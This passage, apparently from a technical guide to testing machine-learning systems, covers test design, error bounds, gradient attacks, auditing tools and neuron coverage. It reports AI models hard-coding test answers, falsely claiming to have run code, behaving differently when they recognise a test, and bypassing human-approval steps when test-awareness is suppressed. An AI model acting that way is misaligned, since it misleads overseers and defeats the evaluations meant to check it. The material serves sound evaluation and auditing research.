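One message per class is therefore too few. If the system fails on 10% of the ways patients describe an allergic reaction, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the problem. With 29 independently chosen wordings, that chance falls below 5% (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). The wordings should come from several sources, such as old messages, nurses' memories and patients who write in Spanish, since one person's 29 versions will probably resemble each other. Testing 29 wordings for every class is rarely practical, so the clinic would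 reserve them for the classes where a miss could do the most harm.

### Combinations of conditions

A system may cope with long messages and with symptoms mentioned at the end, but fail when a long message ends with the symptom. To look for such failures, the tester takes one urgent problem, a throat swelling after a new medicine, and varies five factors with three values each:

- language: English, Spanish or a mixture
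- length: short, medium or long (2,500 characters)
- position of the symptom: start, middle or end
- tone: calm, worried or joking
- writer: patient, parent or carer

The right mark is always "urgent". There are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and 29 wordings of each would come to 7,047 messages.

*Pairwise testing* asks for less. It requires only that every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of each other factor. NIST, the US standards institute, gives a small example with four yes-or-no factors, where five tests cover every pair although there are 16 combinations. The clinic's five factors form ten pairs of factors, and each pair of factors has nine pairs of values, which makes 90 to cover. One test covers ten of them. Nine tests would be enough if none of them repeated a pair, but that turns out to be impossible. Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues (2019), in *On the Structure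 of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*, searched exhaustively by computer and found no design with ten tests, so the minimum is eleven. This one works:

| Test | Language | Length | Symptom | Tone | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Short | Start | Calm | Patient |
| 2 | English | Medium | Middle | Worried | Carer |
| 3 | English | Long | End | Joking | Parent |
| 4 | Mixed | Short | Middle | Worried | Parent |
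| 5 | Spanish | Short | End | Joking | Carer |
| 6 | Spanish | Long | Start | Worried | Parent |
| 7 | Mixed | Medium | Start | Joking | Carer |
| 8 | Spanish | Medium | End | Calm | Parent |
| 9 | Mixed | Long | Middle | Calm | Carer |
| 10 | Spanish | Medium | Middle | Joking | Patient |
| 11 | Mixed | Long | End | Worried | Patient |

A practical design may be somewhat larger. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues give 15 tests for the same five factors, still 94% fewer than 243.

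Tests 3 and 11 would both expose the filter that cuts off the end of long messages. But the tests may miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values combine, because they cover only 110 of the 270 possible three-way combinations. For example, no test uses a long Spanish message with the symptom at the end.

Pairwise testing assumes that most failures need only a few factors to coincide, as *TestifAI* (2026) states explicitly. The method was established for ordinary software, and *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability*, by Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, traces its key insight to NIST studies between 1999 and 2004. It is less clear whether the method works as well for trained models.

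Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, gave models a photograph and a question about it. They damaged the photograph in five ways and the wording of the question in five ways, each at four strengths, and ran all 400 combinations. For two Qwen models, they looked at the questions that the model had answered correctly with no damage and with every kind of damage applied alone. Between 26% and 29% of these questions failed under at least one combination. Of the questions that also passed the 25 strongest combinations, 11% to 14% failed under a weaker one.

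Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 tests per question. Pairwise designs found 53% of the vulnerable questions for one Qwen model and 57% for the other. Starting with the strongest damage found 65% to 68%, and starting with the combinations that had most often made other models fail found about 80%. The study covers only small open models and one kind of task, but it suggests that the clinic should add combinations that have caused failures before, in this system or similar ones.

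A program can also search for combinations of input features that cause failures. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes each input by its style, its content and perturbations such as missing words. It starts with random combinations of these features, has a language model write an input for each, and scores the responses. It then keeps the inputs that come closest to causing a failure, mixes and alters their features, and tries again. In tests of chatbot safety and of assistants that recommend places to drivers, it found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the other methods, which included random choice and a design covering every combination of four features. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, though a tester who has gradients can steer a search more directly.

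### What a clean result proves

Suppose the tester draws urgent messages at random from those the clinic receives, and the system marks every one correctly. If the system misses a share *p* of all such messages, the chance of *n* correct marks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. She looks for the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

This is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. A system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing a result with no misses. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n* for *n* correct marks. Thirty correct marks give a bound of 9.5%, and a hundred give 3.0%. She needs 299 to get below 1%.

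If she draws from all messages and only 5% are urgent, she will need about 299 / 0.05 = 5,980 messages to get 299 urgent ones on average. The number of urgent ones will vary, so she would have to draw about 6,600 to be 95% sure of having enough. A random sample of 1,000 messages would include only about 50 urgent ones, so even with no mistakes, the upper bound on the rate of missed urgent messages would be close to 6%.

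A single miss in 299 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. A tester who wants to allow for one miss and still keep the bound below 1% should plan on 473 urgent messages from the start. She can't discard the missed message and draw another.

Published bounds can differ slightly because researchers use different conventions. Wan and Wang had two people check 300 altered questions, and both found the meaning preserved in every one. The formula above would put the share of questions whose meaning changed below 1.0%. Wan and Wang's figures imply a bound of 1.3% because they used a two-sided interval and a different approximation.

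The messages must also be independent. Suppose the 299 are 23 messages, each worded 13 ways. If the system's mistakes depend mostly on the medical problem and hardly on the wording, she has in effect tested 23 messages, and the bound is about 12%. Failures do cluster in practice. In Wan and Wang's experiment, questions that failed under two or more combinations were about five times as common as they would have been if failures were independent.

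### Where the bound stops applying

The calculation applies only to the population the tester drew her messages from. The eleven pairwise tests can't count towards the 299, because she chose them herself and they don't represent what patients usually write.

A changed population can make a correct bound useless. Suppose 1% of urgent messages at the three original clinics are in Spanish, and the system misses half of those but no others. Its overall miss rate is 0.5%, and it has a 22% chance of getting all 299 messages right. If it does, the tester will correctly report a miss rate below 1%. But if the system moves to a fourth clinic where 40% of urgent messages are in Spanish, it will miss 20% of urgent messages there. Changes over time can also make the bound useless, for instance when doctors start prescribing a medicine whose side effects do not appear in the old messages. The clinic should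 therefore draw a new sample after such changes, and test the system separately on groups that are rare in the data.

People who choose their words to influence the system are a harder problem. Suppose a random sample of 2,995 routine messages produces no false alarms, which puts the false-alarm rate below 0.1%. There could still be a phrase that always moves a message to the urgent queue, if patients rarely use it. If someone discovers it and posts it online, any patient who wants to be seen sooner can copy it. Marijan and Gotlieb make the general point that failing to find an input that fools a model doesn't show that none exists.

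The choice of inputs can greatly change the measured failure rate. In Sorokin and colleagues' safety tests, guided search produced on average 2.2 times the failure rate of the best alternative on the same models. Neither rate shows how often ordinary users would encounter failures, because the researchers deliberately wrote malicious requests. The clinic's tester should therefore report the results of any such search separately from those of her random sample.

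## Using the model's internals to choose and interpret tests

A guided search has to run every changed message to find out whether the change helped. A tester who can compute gradients can estimate which changes will matter before testing them. Activations can later help her understand what produced a result. Both gradients and activations can mislead her, and in one large comparison, the tools that used a model's internals found fewer hidden faults than the best tools that didn't.

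### Finding the worst case with gradients

A simple model might multiply each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and add up the results to get a score. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the tester may change each input by at most 0.1, changing one input moves the score by at most 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

In this model the gradient for each input is just its weight, so the sign of the gradient shows which way to move that input to raise the score. If the tester moves all 1,000 inputs the right way, the small effects add up. If she picks the directions at random, most of them cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

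```
worst case:     1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0
random signs:  √1,000 × 0.001 ≈ 0.03
```

Suppose the model's decision would flip if the score moved by 0.5. A random choice of signs has less than one chance in 10⁵⁰ of moving it that far, so a million random tests would almost certainly all pass. Using the gradient to choose the signs flips the decision on the first attempt.

A tester without gradients can still work out every weight from 1,001 queries by changing one input at a time, if the model returns its score. If it returns only a label such as "urgent", she learns much less from each query. Casper and colleagues accordingly describe white-box attacks as more efficient and more reliable at finding unusual failures. They add that a system that withstands white-box attacks offers stronger assurance than one that has withstood only black-box attacks.

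Real networks are harder to attack than this model because their gradients change from one input to the next. Attack programs therefore take a small step, recompute the gradient and repeat. They may still find a damaging change but miss the worst one.

Text adds another difficulty because a word can't be changed by a small amount, as a number can. A language model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. Gradients measure how each of these numbers affects the score, so the tester can use them to estimate how swapping one word for another would change the score.

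Suppose a patient writes "my chest feels tight", and each word has only two numbers instead of the usual thousands. The numbers for "tight" are (1.0, 0.2) and those for "funny" are (0.1, 0.6), so the swap changes them by (−0.9, 0.4). If the gradient of the "urgent" score at that position is (0.8, −0.5), the estimated effect is:

```
0.8 × (−0.9) + (−0.5) × 0.4 = −0.92
```

If the original message scored 0.6 and the system marks anything above zero as urgent, the estimate implies that "my chest feels funny" would go in the routine queue. A program can make the same estimate for every word in the vocabulary without running the model again. The tester then has to run the most promising messages through the model, because a gradient-based estimate can be poor when the numbers representing the two words are very different. A nurse also has to check that each message is still urgent, because the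 search might well suggest "my chest feels fine".

### What the design suggests testing

Some useful knowledge of a system's internals doesn't require gradients. One example is the filter's 2,000-character limit. Another is the *context length* of the clinic's model, which is the most text it can process at once, measured in tokens.

Suppose the clinic lets the model read medical records, and the software accepts at most 4,096 tokens. The instructions take 600 and a long record takes 3,000, which leaves 496 for the patient's message. At about four characters per token, a 2,000-character message in English needs 500 tokens and doesn't quite fit. A Spanish message of the same length might need about 670, because many systems split other languages into smaller pieces than English. If the software drops whatever doesn't fit, patients with long records who write long messages in Spanish are most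 at risk. A tester who knew only the character limit would probably try long messages with short records, and those tests would all pass.

Testers can also use knowledge of tokenization to choose smaller variations in the input. Misspelling a medicine's name changes the sequence of tokens the model receives, and so does writing a temperature as "38,5", with the comma usual in Spain.

Knowing the design also lets the tester isolate a component. Suppose that 12 of 100 urgent messages end up in the routine queue. She sends the same 100 messages to the model without the filter, and it misclassifies only 3, all among the original 12. The filter probably caused the other 9 errors, and retraining the model would not fix those.

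Filters also complicate the testing of large commercial systems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that these two models, the company's most capable, are the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the tests and safeguards of the June versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describes how those safeguards work. When a filter in Anthropic's apps detects a sensitive topic, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over the request. Fable 5 therefore scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, far below what the underlying model can do. Software that connects to Fable 5 directly doesn't switch models by default, so the same request can produce different results through a direct connection than in an app.

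Testing a model without its filters can miss problems that the filters cause. For the September versions, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports about 720 automated investigations per model with the filters switched on. Several behaviour scores got slightly worse when the filters handed conversations to older models, because those models behaved less well, though they were also less able to help with anything harmful.

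### When gradients mislead

A gradient-based attack may find nothing because the gradients are useless. Suppose the developers of the 1,000-input model add a step that rounds each input to the nearest multiple of 0.2. A tiny change to an input now usually has no effect, because the input still rounds to the same number. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the attack has no direction to follow and the model looks robust.

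But the rounding gives almost no protection. If the tester moves every input by 0.1 in the direction she would have chosen before, about half of them round to the next multiple, a change of 0.2 each. The score moves by about 500 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 1.0, the same as without rounding. To find this attack, she only has to ignore the rounding step when she computes the gradients.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that this problem was common in research on image classifiers. Many published defences against small, deliberately chosen changes to images had reportedly withstood gradient-based attacks, but several recent ones worked mainly by making gradients uninformative. Some included steps with no useful gradient, some added randomness, and others used such long chains of computation that the gradients became vanishingly small or extremely large. Replacing a step that had no useful gradient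 with a smooth approximation, or averaging the gradients over many random draws, often defeated the defence.

Researchers who evaluate defences now design an attack for each defence instead of running a standard one, and they also try attacks that don't use gradients. If a black-box attack succeeds where a white-box attack fails, something is wrong with the white-box attack, because the white-box attacker could have run the black-box one too. Researchers also increase the permitted change until the attack may replace the whole picture, and if it still fails, the attack must be broken.

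The clinic could run into this problem without intending any defence. If its supplier puts a spelling corrector in front of the model, a tester who computes gradients on the model alone will find misspellings that the corrector removes. She will also miss any harm the corrector does, such as changing an unfamiliar medicine's name to an ordinary word. She can use gradients to find candidate messages, but she has to run those messages through the whole system.

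### Do internal tools find more hidden faults?

Gradients are useful when the tester already knows which output she wants to change, but often she doesn't know what is wrong, or whether anything is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that examine a model's internals help in that situation.

Researchers gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with public weights, one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included agreeing with users even when they were wrong, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations demonstrating it. None readily admitted to its behaviour, and half of each group resisted questioning more strongly, which made four groups of 14 models.

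An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. In one configuration it could only chat with the model. In the other twelve it could also use one tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if another model judged any of them right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every configuration 16 times on every model, for 896 runs per configuration and 11,648 in total.

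| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internals? | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's next message, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9% |
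| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the agent gives the model raw text to continue, without the format of a conversation. In prefilling, the agent writes the beginning of the model's answer. Both are black-box methods, but they need more control than an ordinary chat window offers. Steering changes the model's activations while it runs.

The other four internal tools were a second kind of steering and three ways of making activations readable. The average effect of all five tools depended heavily on the group of models. Among the less resistant models, success rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% for those trained on documents, but stayed at about 34% for those trained on conversations. Among the more resistant models, the tools lowered success by 3.5 points in the document group and 3.8 in the conversation group.

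The best black-box tool, text completion with a helper, also did much better on some groups of models than others. It found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the less resistant document-trained models and 82.6% on the more resistant ones. On the more resistant models trained on conversations, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse. Nobody knows which group most resembles a future model whose fault was not planted deliberately, so the overall averages are a poor guide to how well a tool would work on such a model.

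### Why a good tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the agent that used it, which they call the "tool-to-agent gap". One cause was that agents neglected good tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never used it. Agents given prefilling often began the model's answer with words the model would probably have used anyway.

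Other tools hindered the agents. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents spent their time investigating these false confessions. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and missed behaviours that ordinary questions would have revealed.

Even good evidence didn't always lead to the right guess. In one case, a model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. From this model's activations, one tool picked out some related to the format of competitive programming problems. The agents had a strong clue, but they then asked general questions about coding and never looked for the cheating.

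Internal tools did sometimes help. One behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation, which appeared only when users discussed specific laws. In one of the document-trained models, agents with chat alone found it in 1 of 16 runs. They found it in 8 with a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations down into features a person can interpret, and in 14 with a tool that answers questions about activations in words. Two of the black-box tools with helpers did slightly better, at 15. None of the internal tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. When agents with a helper had this model generate users' messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agents followed these up and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

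These results weaken the case for white-box access, though less than the gap between 58.0% and the internal tools' scores suggests. The three best tools owed most of their success to the helper model, without which they did no better than chat. Three of the five internal tools read activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, so the comparison was partly between varied prompts and fixed ones. None of the five used gradients to search for inputs or trained the models further, both of which Casper and colleagues rely on when they argue for deeper access. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use a tool well, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026.

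However, internal tools might do worse on real faults than they did here. All the main results come from one base model, and its behaviours came from narrow additional training, which may leave clearer traces inside a model than a fault that developed gradually.

Extra access can't itself hurt a tester, but a misleading tool can, by wasting her time. If she had a week to test the clinic system, she would do better to start by having another model write hundreds of varied messages to it. If the replies suggested, for example, that the system treats one clinic's patients differently, she could examine the activations for that difference.

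### Using activations to explain a result

Reading activations is often more useful after a test has produced an odd result. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. According to Anthropic's paper *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a tool that describes activations in words helped researchers find the training data responsible.

The tool consists of two copies of the model. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. A description therefore has to carry information about the activation, but training doesn't directly reward it for being true or easy to understand.

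For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave this tool to an AI investigator and had it review conversations that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. In one, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second strategy had won decisively in its own runs. A tester who knew that the model had no way to run code could tell that the report was false without the tool. But the tool's descriptions of the activations at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session", which suggested that the model wasn't simply confused.

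In another conversation, a simulated user had become heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model declined to make major decisions for the user and kept pointing them towards friends and a therapist, which would have passed any ordinary test. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the tool described the activations in terms such as "reward-model scoring example". The model appeared to be representing the conversation as an exercise that someone would grade. The transcript alone can't show whether it would behave as well with a real user.

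### How often models represent a situation as a test

Anthropic has tried to measure how common this is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports results from the system card for Mythos 5.2, a model released in November 2026. An AI investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed each conversation from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

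Cheema criticises the card for saying little or nothing about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, the 43% figure can't show whether the audit underestimates how often the model would misbehave in similar real situations. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 audit conversations, and that all 20 are among the 570 that score below 6. If awareness made no difference, the best estimate of its misbehaviour rate in similar real situations is 2%. If awareness prevented misbehaviour that would otherwise have been just as common in the other 430, the estimate is 20/570, or about 3.5%.

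The June card for Mythos 5 has more detail on how reliable such measurements are. Anthropic compared three of them:

- The first records activations on pairs of prompts, such as one that describes a test and one that describes an ordinary conversation, and subtracts one from the other to get a direction. If the test prompt gives (3, 1) on two neurons and the ordinary prompt gives (1, 2), the direction is (2, −1). A new activation of (2, 0) then scores 2 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 4, while one of (1, 2) scores 0, so the first looks more like a test.
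- The second counts how often the tool that describes activations in words mentions a test.
- The third simply asks the model, at the end of the conversation, how likely it is that the conversation was artificial.

All three methods gave higher scores to tests than to real use overall, and higher scores to more suspicious scenarios, but their scores agreed only weakly. The first method scored audits based on real coding sessions close to genuine sessions, while the other two scored them clearly higher. Anthropic says the methods may be capturing different kinds of awareness, or some may be noisy or flawed. A single percentage for "awareness" therefore depends a good deal on the method used to measure it.

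### What happens when researchers suppress it

Researchers can also subtract a small amount of the "test" direction from the model's activations while it runs and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 on 200 scenarios, chosen to include many in which the model had mentioned being tested. It tried three directions related to tests and five control directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

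One of the three directions came from prompts about agents that behave differently when someone is watching. Suppressing this direction made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. The largest increases were in accepting claims of authorisation that the model couldn't verify and bypassing steps that required human approval. The model still rarely helped with weapons of mass destruction. In the conversations that changed most, the model often still noted a concern in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. Anthropic takes this as a sign that test awareness affects whether the model acts on a concern more than whether it notices one.

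The other two directions had weaker and less consistent effects. The control directions also changed the amount of misbehaviour, about as much as the strongest direction did or less, so some of the increase may have come simply from disturbing the network. A direction can also carry other meanings, and Anthropic found signs that one of the three makes the model friendlier and more conversational. Anthropic remains fairly confident that it can detect major problems in Mythos 5, partly because earlier models behaved in real use much as its tests had predicted. The experiment supports only the conclusion that ordinary test results for this model probably look somewhat better than they should.

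Experiments like this one are part of Apollo Research's case for white-box access. Such access would let outsiders repeat the experiment with better controls, but they would still need a way to decide which measure of awareness to trust.

### Checking the same thing from outside

Some of this can also be tested with prompts alone. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, using a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%).

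In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference to its success rate, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the test measured moved the rate substantially in opposite directions.

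The two findings may be compatible, because peralice's added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. If so, it matters what a model represents a test as being for, and a measure of whether it represents a situation as a test leaves that out. Hsu and Arnesen's results also show that a test can make a model look worse than it is. A tester who assumed that tests always make models look better, and lowered every score to compensate, would have made these six models look even worse.

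The clinic's model may be too simple for any of this to matter, but its tester can easily check. Invented messages, unlike real ones, tend to have tidy spelling and a single symptom each. She could take 50 of each kind, ask the model how likely each message is to be artificial, and compare the scores in all 2,500 pairs of one invented and one real message. If the invented message scores higher in about 1,250 pairs, the model can't tell them apart. If it scores higher in 2,000, she should rewrite her messages to look more like patients' own and see whether any of the marks change.

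## Whether covering the model's neurons measures how good the tests are

The clinic's tester now has messages from the requirements, random draws and guided searches, and she wants to know whether they are enough. For ordinary software, code coverage gives part of the answer. Tests can't find a fault in a line they never run, though the library's 60-day test showed that a line can run and still be wrong.

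Researchers proposed neuron coverage in 2017 to measure how thoroughly tests exercise a neural network. Later evidence suggests that it reflects how varied the tests are but is a poor indicator of whether they find errors.

### How aviation uses code coverage

Makers of aircraft software follow a guidance document called DO-178C. Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, explains that engineers first derive their tests from the requirements, then use structural coverage analysis to find out "which code structure, including interfaces between components, was not exercised". Holloway stresses that this analysis is a check on the tests and not a form of testing. If the tests already cover enough of the code, engineers don't have to write more.

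Suppose the clinic's supplier does this for the filter in front of the model. All the requirement-based tests pass, but they skip one branch of the code. An engineer reads that branch and finds that it deletes any message containing a web link. No requirement asks for this, so nobody had thought to test it. A patient who linked to a photograph of a rash would never get an answer.

Code coverage missed the library's absent age rule, but it is better at finding functions that nobody asked for. Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, explain that structural coverage generally finds these functions, which a comparison of the tests with the requirements tends to miss. According to *SWE-189*, a page of NASA's software handbook, uncovered code has one of four causes, such as a missing requirement, and the project manager has to act on each.

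The coverage that DO-178C demands depends on how critical the software is:

| Level | Coverage required |
|---|---|
| A (most critical) | Every decision comes out both ways, and each condition in it is shown to affect the result by itself |
| B | Every decision comes out both ways |
| C | Every statement runs at least once |
| D | None |

The rule for level A is called *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC. Suppose the corrected library program charges a fee only if the book is late and the borrower is at least 12. Testing an adult with a late book and an adult with a book returned on time produces both outcomes, which is enough for level B. But these two tests don't show that age matters. Level A needs a third test, a child under 12 with a late book, which differs from the first test only in age and changes the result.

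Ten conditions joined in this way have 1,024 combinations, but eleven tests can satisfy MC/DC. Holloway calls the rule a compromise because the committee wanted engineers to explore the logic fully but accepted that this was impractical. There is little official explanation for the lower levels. For level C, the committee simply "deemed" statement coverage satisfactory.

### From lines of code to neurons

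This procedure is uninformative for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can reach 100% structural coverage. Pei, Cao and colleagues had found the same for most of the systems they tested in *DeepXplore* (2017). They also found that a single random input activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, and proposed *neuron coverage* as a better measure.

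To compute it, the tester chooses a threshold *t*. A neuron is covered if at least one test input pushes its output above *t*. If *N* is the set of all neurons and *T* the set of test inputs, then:

```
              number of neurons n in N with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T
coverage(T) = -------------------------------------------------------------------
                                  number of neurons in N
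```

The formula printed in the 2017 paper counts a neuron as covered only if every input activates it, but in the method the paper describes, one input is enough. In the paper's example, a picture of a red car activates five of a network's eight neurons, so coverage is 62.5%.

Pei and colleagues argued that ordinary test sets leave unusual behaviour unexplored. Suppose one neuron responds to red things and another to noses. A random set of pictures will rarely include a clown, so it usually won't test what the network does when both neurons are active. But covering both neurons doesn't require a picture of a clown either, because a red car covers one and an ordinary face covers the other.

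The program DeepXplore took three networks trained for the same task and used gradients to alter an input until one network disagreed with the others. At the same time, it tried to activate a neuron that no earlier test had activated. It found thousands of errors across 15 networks. One driving network steered correctly in one picture but into the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker.

These errors are weak evidence that neuron coverage measures how good the tests are, because the search also rewarded disagreement between the networks. Pei and colleagues noted that high coverage alone might not expose many errors.

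### A network with three neurons

A very small network shows how little neuron coverage can guarantee. Suppose its first input, x1, is 1 if a patient's message mentions chest pain and 0 otherwise, and its second, x2, does the same for breathlessness. A message should be marked urgent if it mentions either symptom. Three hidden neurons compute x1, x2 and x1 + x2. The network multiplies each neuron's output by a weight, adds the results, and marks the message urgent if the total is above zero.

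A message that mentions both symptoms gives the hidden neurons the values 1, 1 and 2. With a threshold of 0, this single test covers all three neurons, so neuron coverage is 100%. The table shows the network's scores for three messages under different output weights.

| Output weights | Both symptoms | Chest pain only | Breathlessness only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| −2, 1, 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
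| −1, −1, −1 | −4 | −2 | −2 |

With the weights in the top row, the network is right every time. With those in the middle row, it passes the test but sends a patient with only chest pain to the routine queue. With those in the bottom row, it gets everything wrong. Coverage is 100% in all three cases because the calculation doesn't use the output weights.

The choice of threshold also matters. If the tester raises it to 1.5, the same message covers only the third neuron, and no message can cover the other two. If a developer then doubles the outputs of those two neurons and halves their output weights, the network still gives every message the same score, but coverage rises from 33% to 100%.

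Neuron coverage also doesn't let testers trace gaps to requirements, which is what makes structural coverage useful in aviation. An engineer who finds an uncovered line of code can read it and ask which requirement it serves. But if the clinic's tester learns that no message has activated neuron 48,213, she doesn't know what kind of message would activate it, or whether a patient would ever write one.

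### Finer ways of counting

Researchers have proposed many refinements. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, compare several and provide a tool that measures them. The main ones are:

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| k-multisection | The range of values each neuron took on the training data, cut into k sections: how many sections the tests reach |
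| Neuron boundary | How often the tests push neurons above or below that range |
| Strong activation | How many neurons the tests push above that range |
| Top-k | How many neurons are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test |
| Sign-sign, based on MC/DC | How often a change of sign in one neuron, with the rest of its layer unchanged, changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer |
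| NLC | How much the neurons in a layer vary, separately and together, across the tests |
| Causality-aware | How many connections between neurons have a detectable effect during the tests |

For example, suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 on the training data, and the tester divides this range into ten equal sections. Three tests that give outputs of 0.4, 0.7 and 3.2 cover two sections, because the first two outputs fall in the same one. A test that gives 11 falls outside all ten sections, but it counts towards boundary coverage and strong activation.

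These criteria distinguish between sets of tests that get the same score under basic neuron coverage. They still don't measure whether the answers are right. Any criterion calculated from the three hidden neurons in the small network would give the same result for all three sets of output weights.

Doubts about neuron coverage appeared early. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared 100 networks on 25 measures and found that coverage correlated only weakly with how well a network withstood deliberate changes to its inputs. In 2020 Harel-Canada and colleagues added a reward for neuron coverage to programs that generate attacks on networks. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and drew a less balanced mix of answers. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), which proposed its own neuron-based testing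 method, already accepted that high coverage doesn't indicate effective tests.

### Evidence from language models

Most of this early work used image classifiers. In *Antidote or Placebo*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. Their main results come from BERT, T5 and Llama-2, which have between 110 million and 7 billion parameters. The models sorted news articles, judged the sentiment of reviews, recognised equivalent questions and decided whether one sentence followed from another. T5 and Llama-2 also translated and summarised texts.

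The researchers measured seven criteria: basic neuron coverage, k-multisection, boundary, strong activation, two versions of NLC, and causality-aware coverage. They tried three thresholds for neuron coverage and three values of k, which brought the total to eleven settings. Testing these on three types of model gave 33 configurations for the classification tasks.

Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. They made small changes to letters or words to produce two more sets of the same size, one in which the model's answer stayed the same and one in which it became wrong. For instance, changing "How" to "Htow" in a question about medicine didn't affect the answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made it wrong.

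Adding the texts that caused errors often raised coverage considerably. For Llama-2, strong activation coverage rose from 45% to between 62% and 68%, depending on how the researchers had altered the texts. But harmless changes raised coverage almost as much, by an average of 21.8 percentage points in models of Llama-2's type, compared with 22.6 for the changes that caused errors. Across all configurations, the average difference was about 0.3 points (the abstract gives 0.32% and the results text 0.28%). The difference was statistically significant for several criteria, but much too small to help a tester. If new messages raise coverage at the clinic, the tester learns that they are new, but almost nothing about whether the model got them wrong.

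Basic neuron coverage sometimes couldn't rise. At the lowest threshold, BERT's original texts already covered 100% of its neurons, just as one message covered all the neurons in the small network.

To test whether coverage measures variety, the researchers then compared the original texts with sets made by slightly altering a small sample of them many times. A good measure of variety should rank the original texts highest, a large set of near-copies next and a smaller set of near-copies last. Coverage gave this order in 26 of the 33 configurations, and the paper's tables show 44 of 55 when translation and summarisation are included. Boundary, strong activation and causality-aware coverage gave this order every time, but the two versions of NLC did so in only 4 out of 10 configurations.

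Coverage was an even better indicator of whether a test set included more than one class. In 30 of 33 configurations, coverage was lowest for 2,500 texts from one class, higher for 5,000 from the same class, and highest for 5,000 split equally between two classes.

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search for new errors. A program altered 1,000 texts by substituting synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. If an altered text raised coverage, the program kept it to alter further. Each method generated 10,000 texts.

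| Guidance | Texts that caused errors | Added computing time |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | about 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | about 115 seconds |
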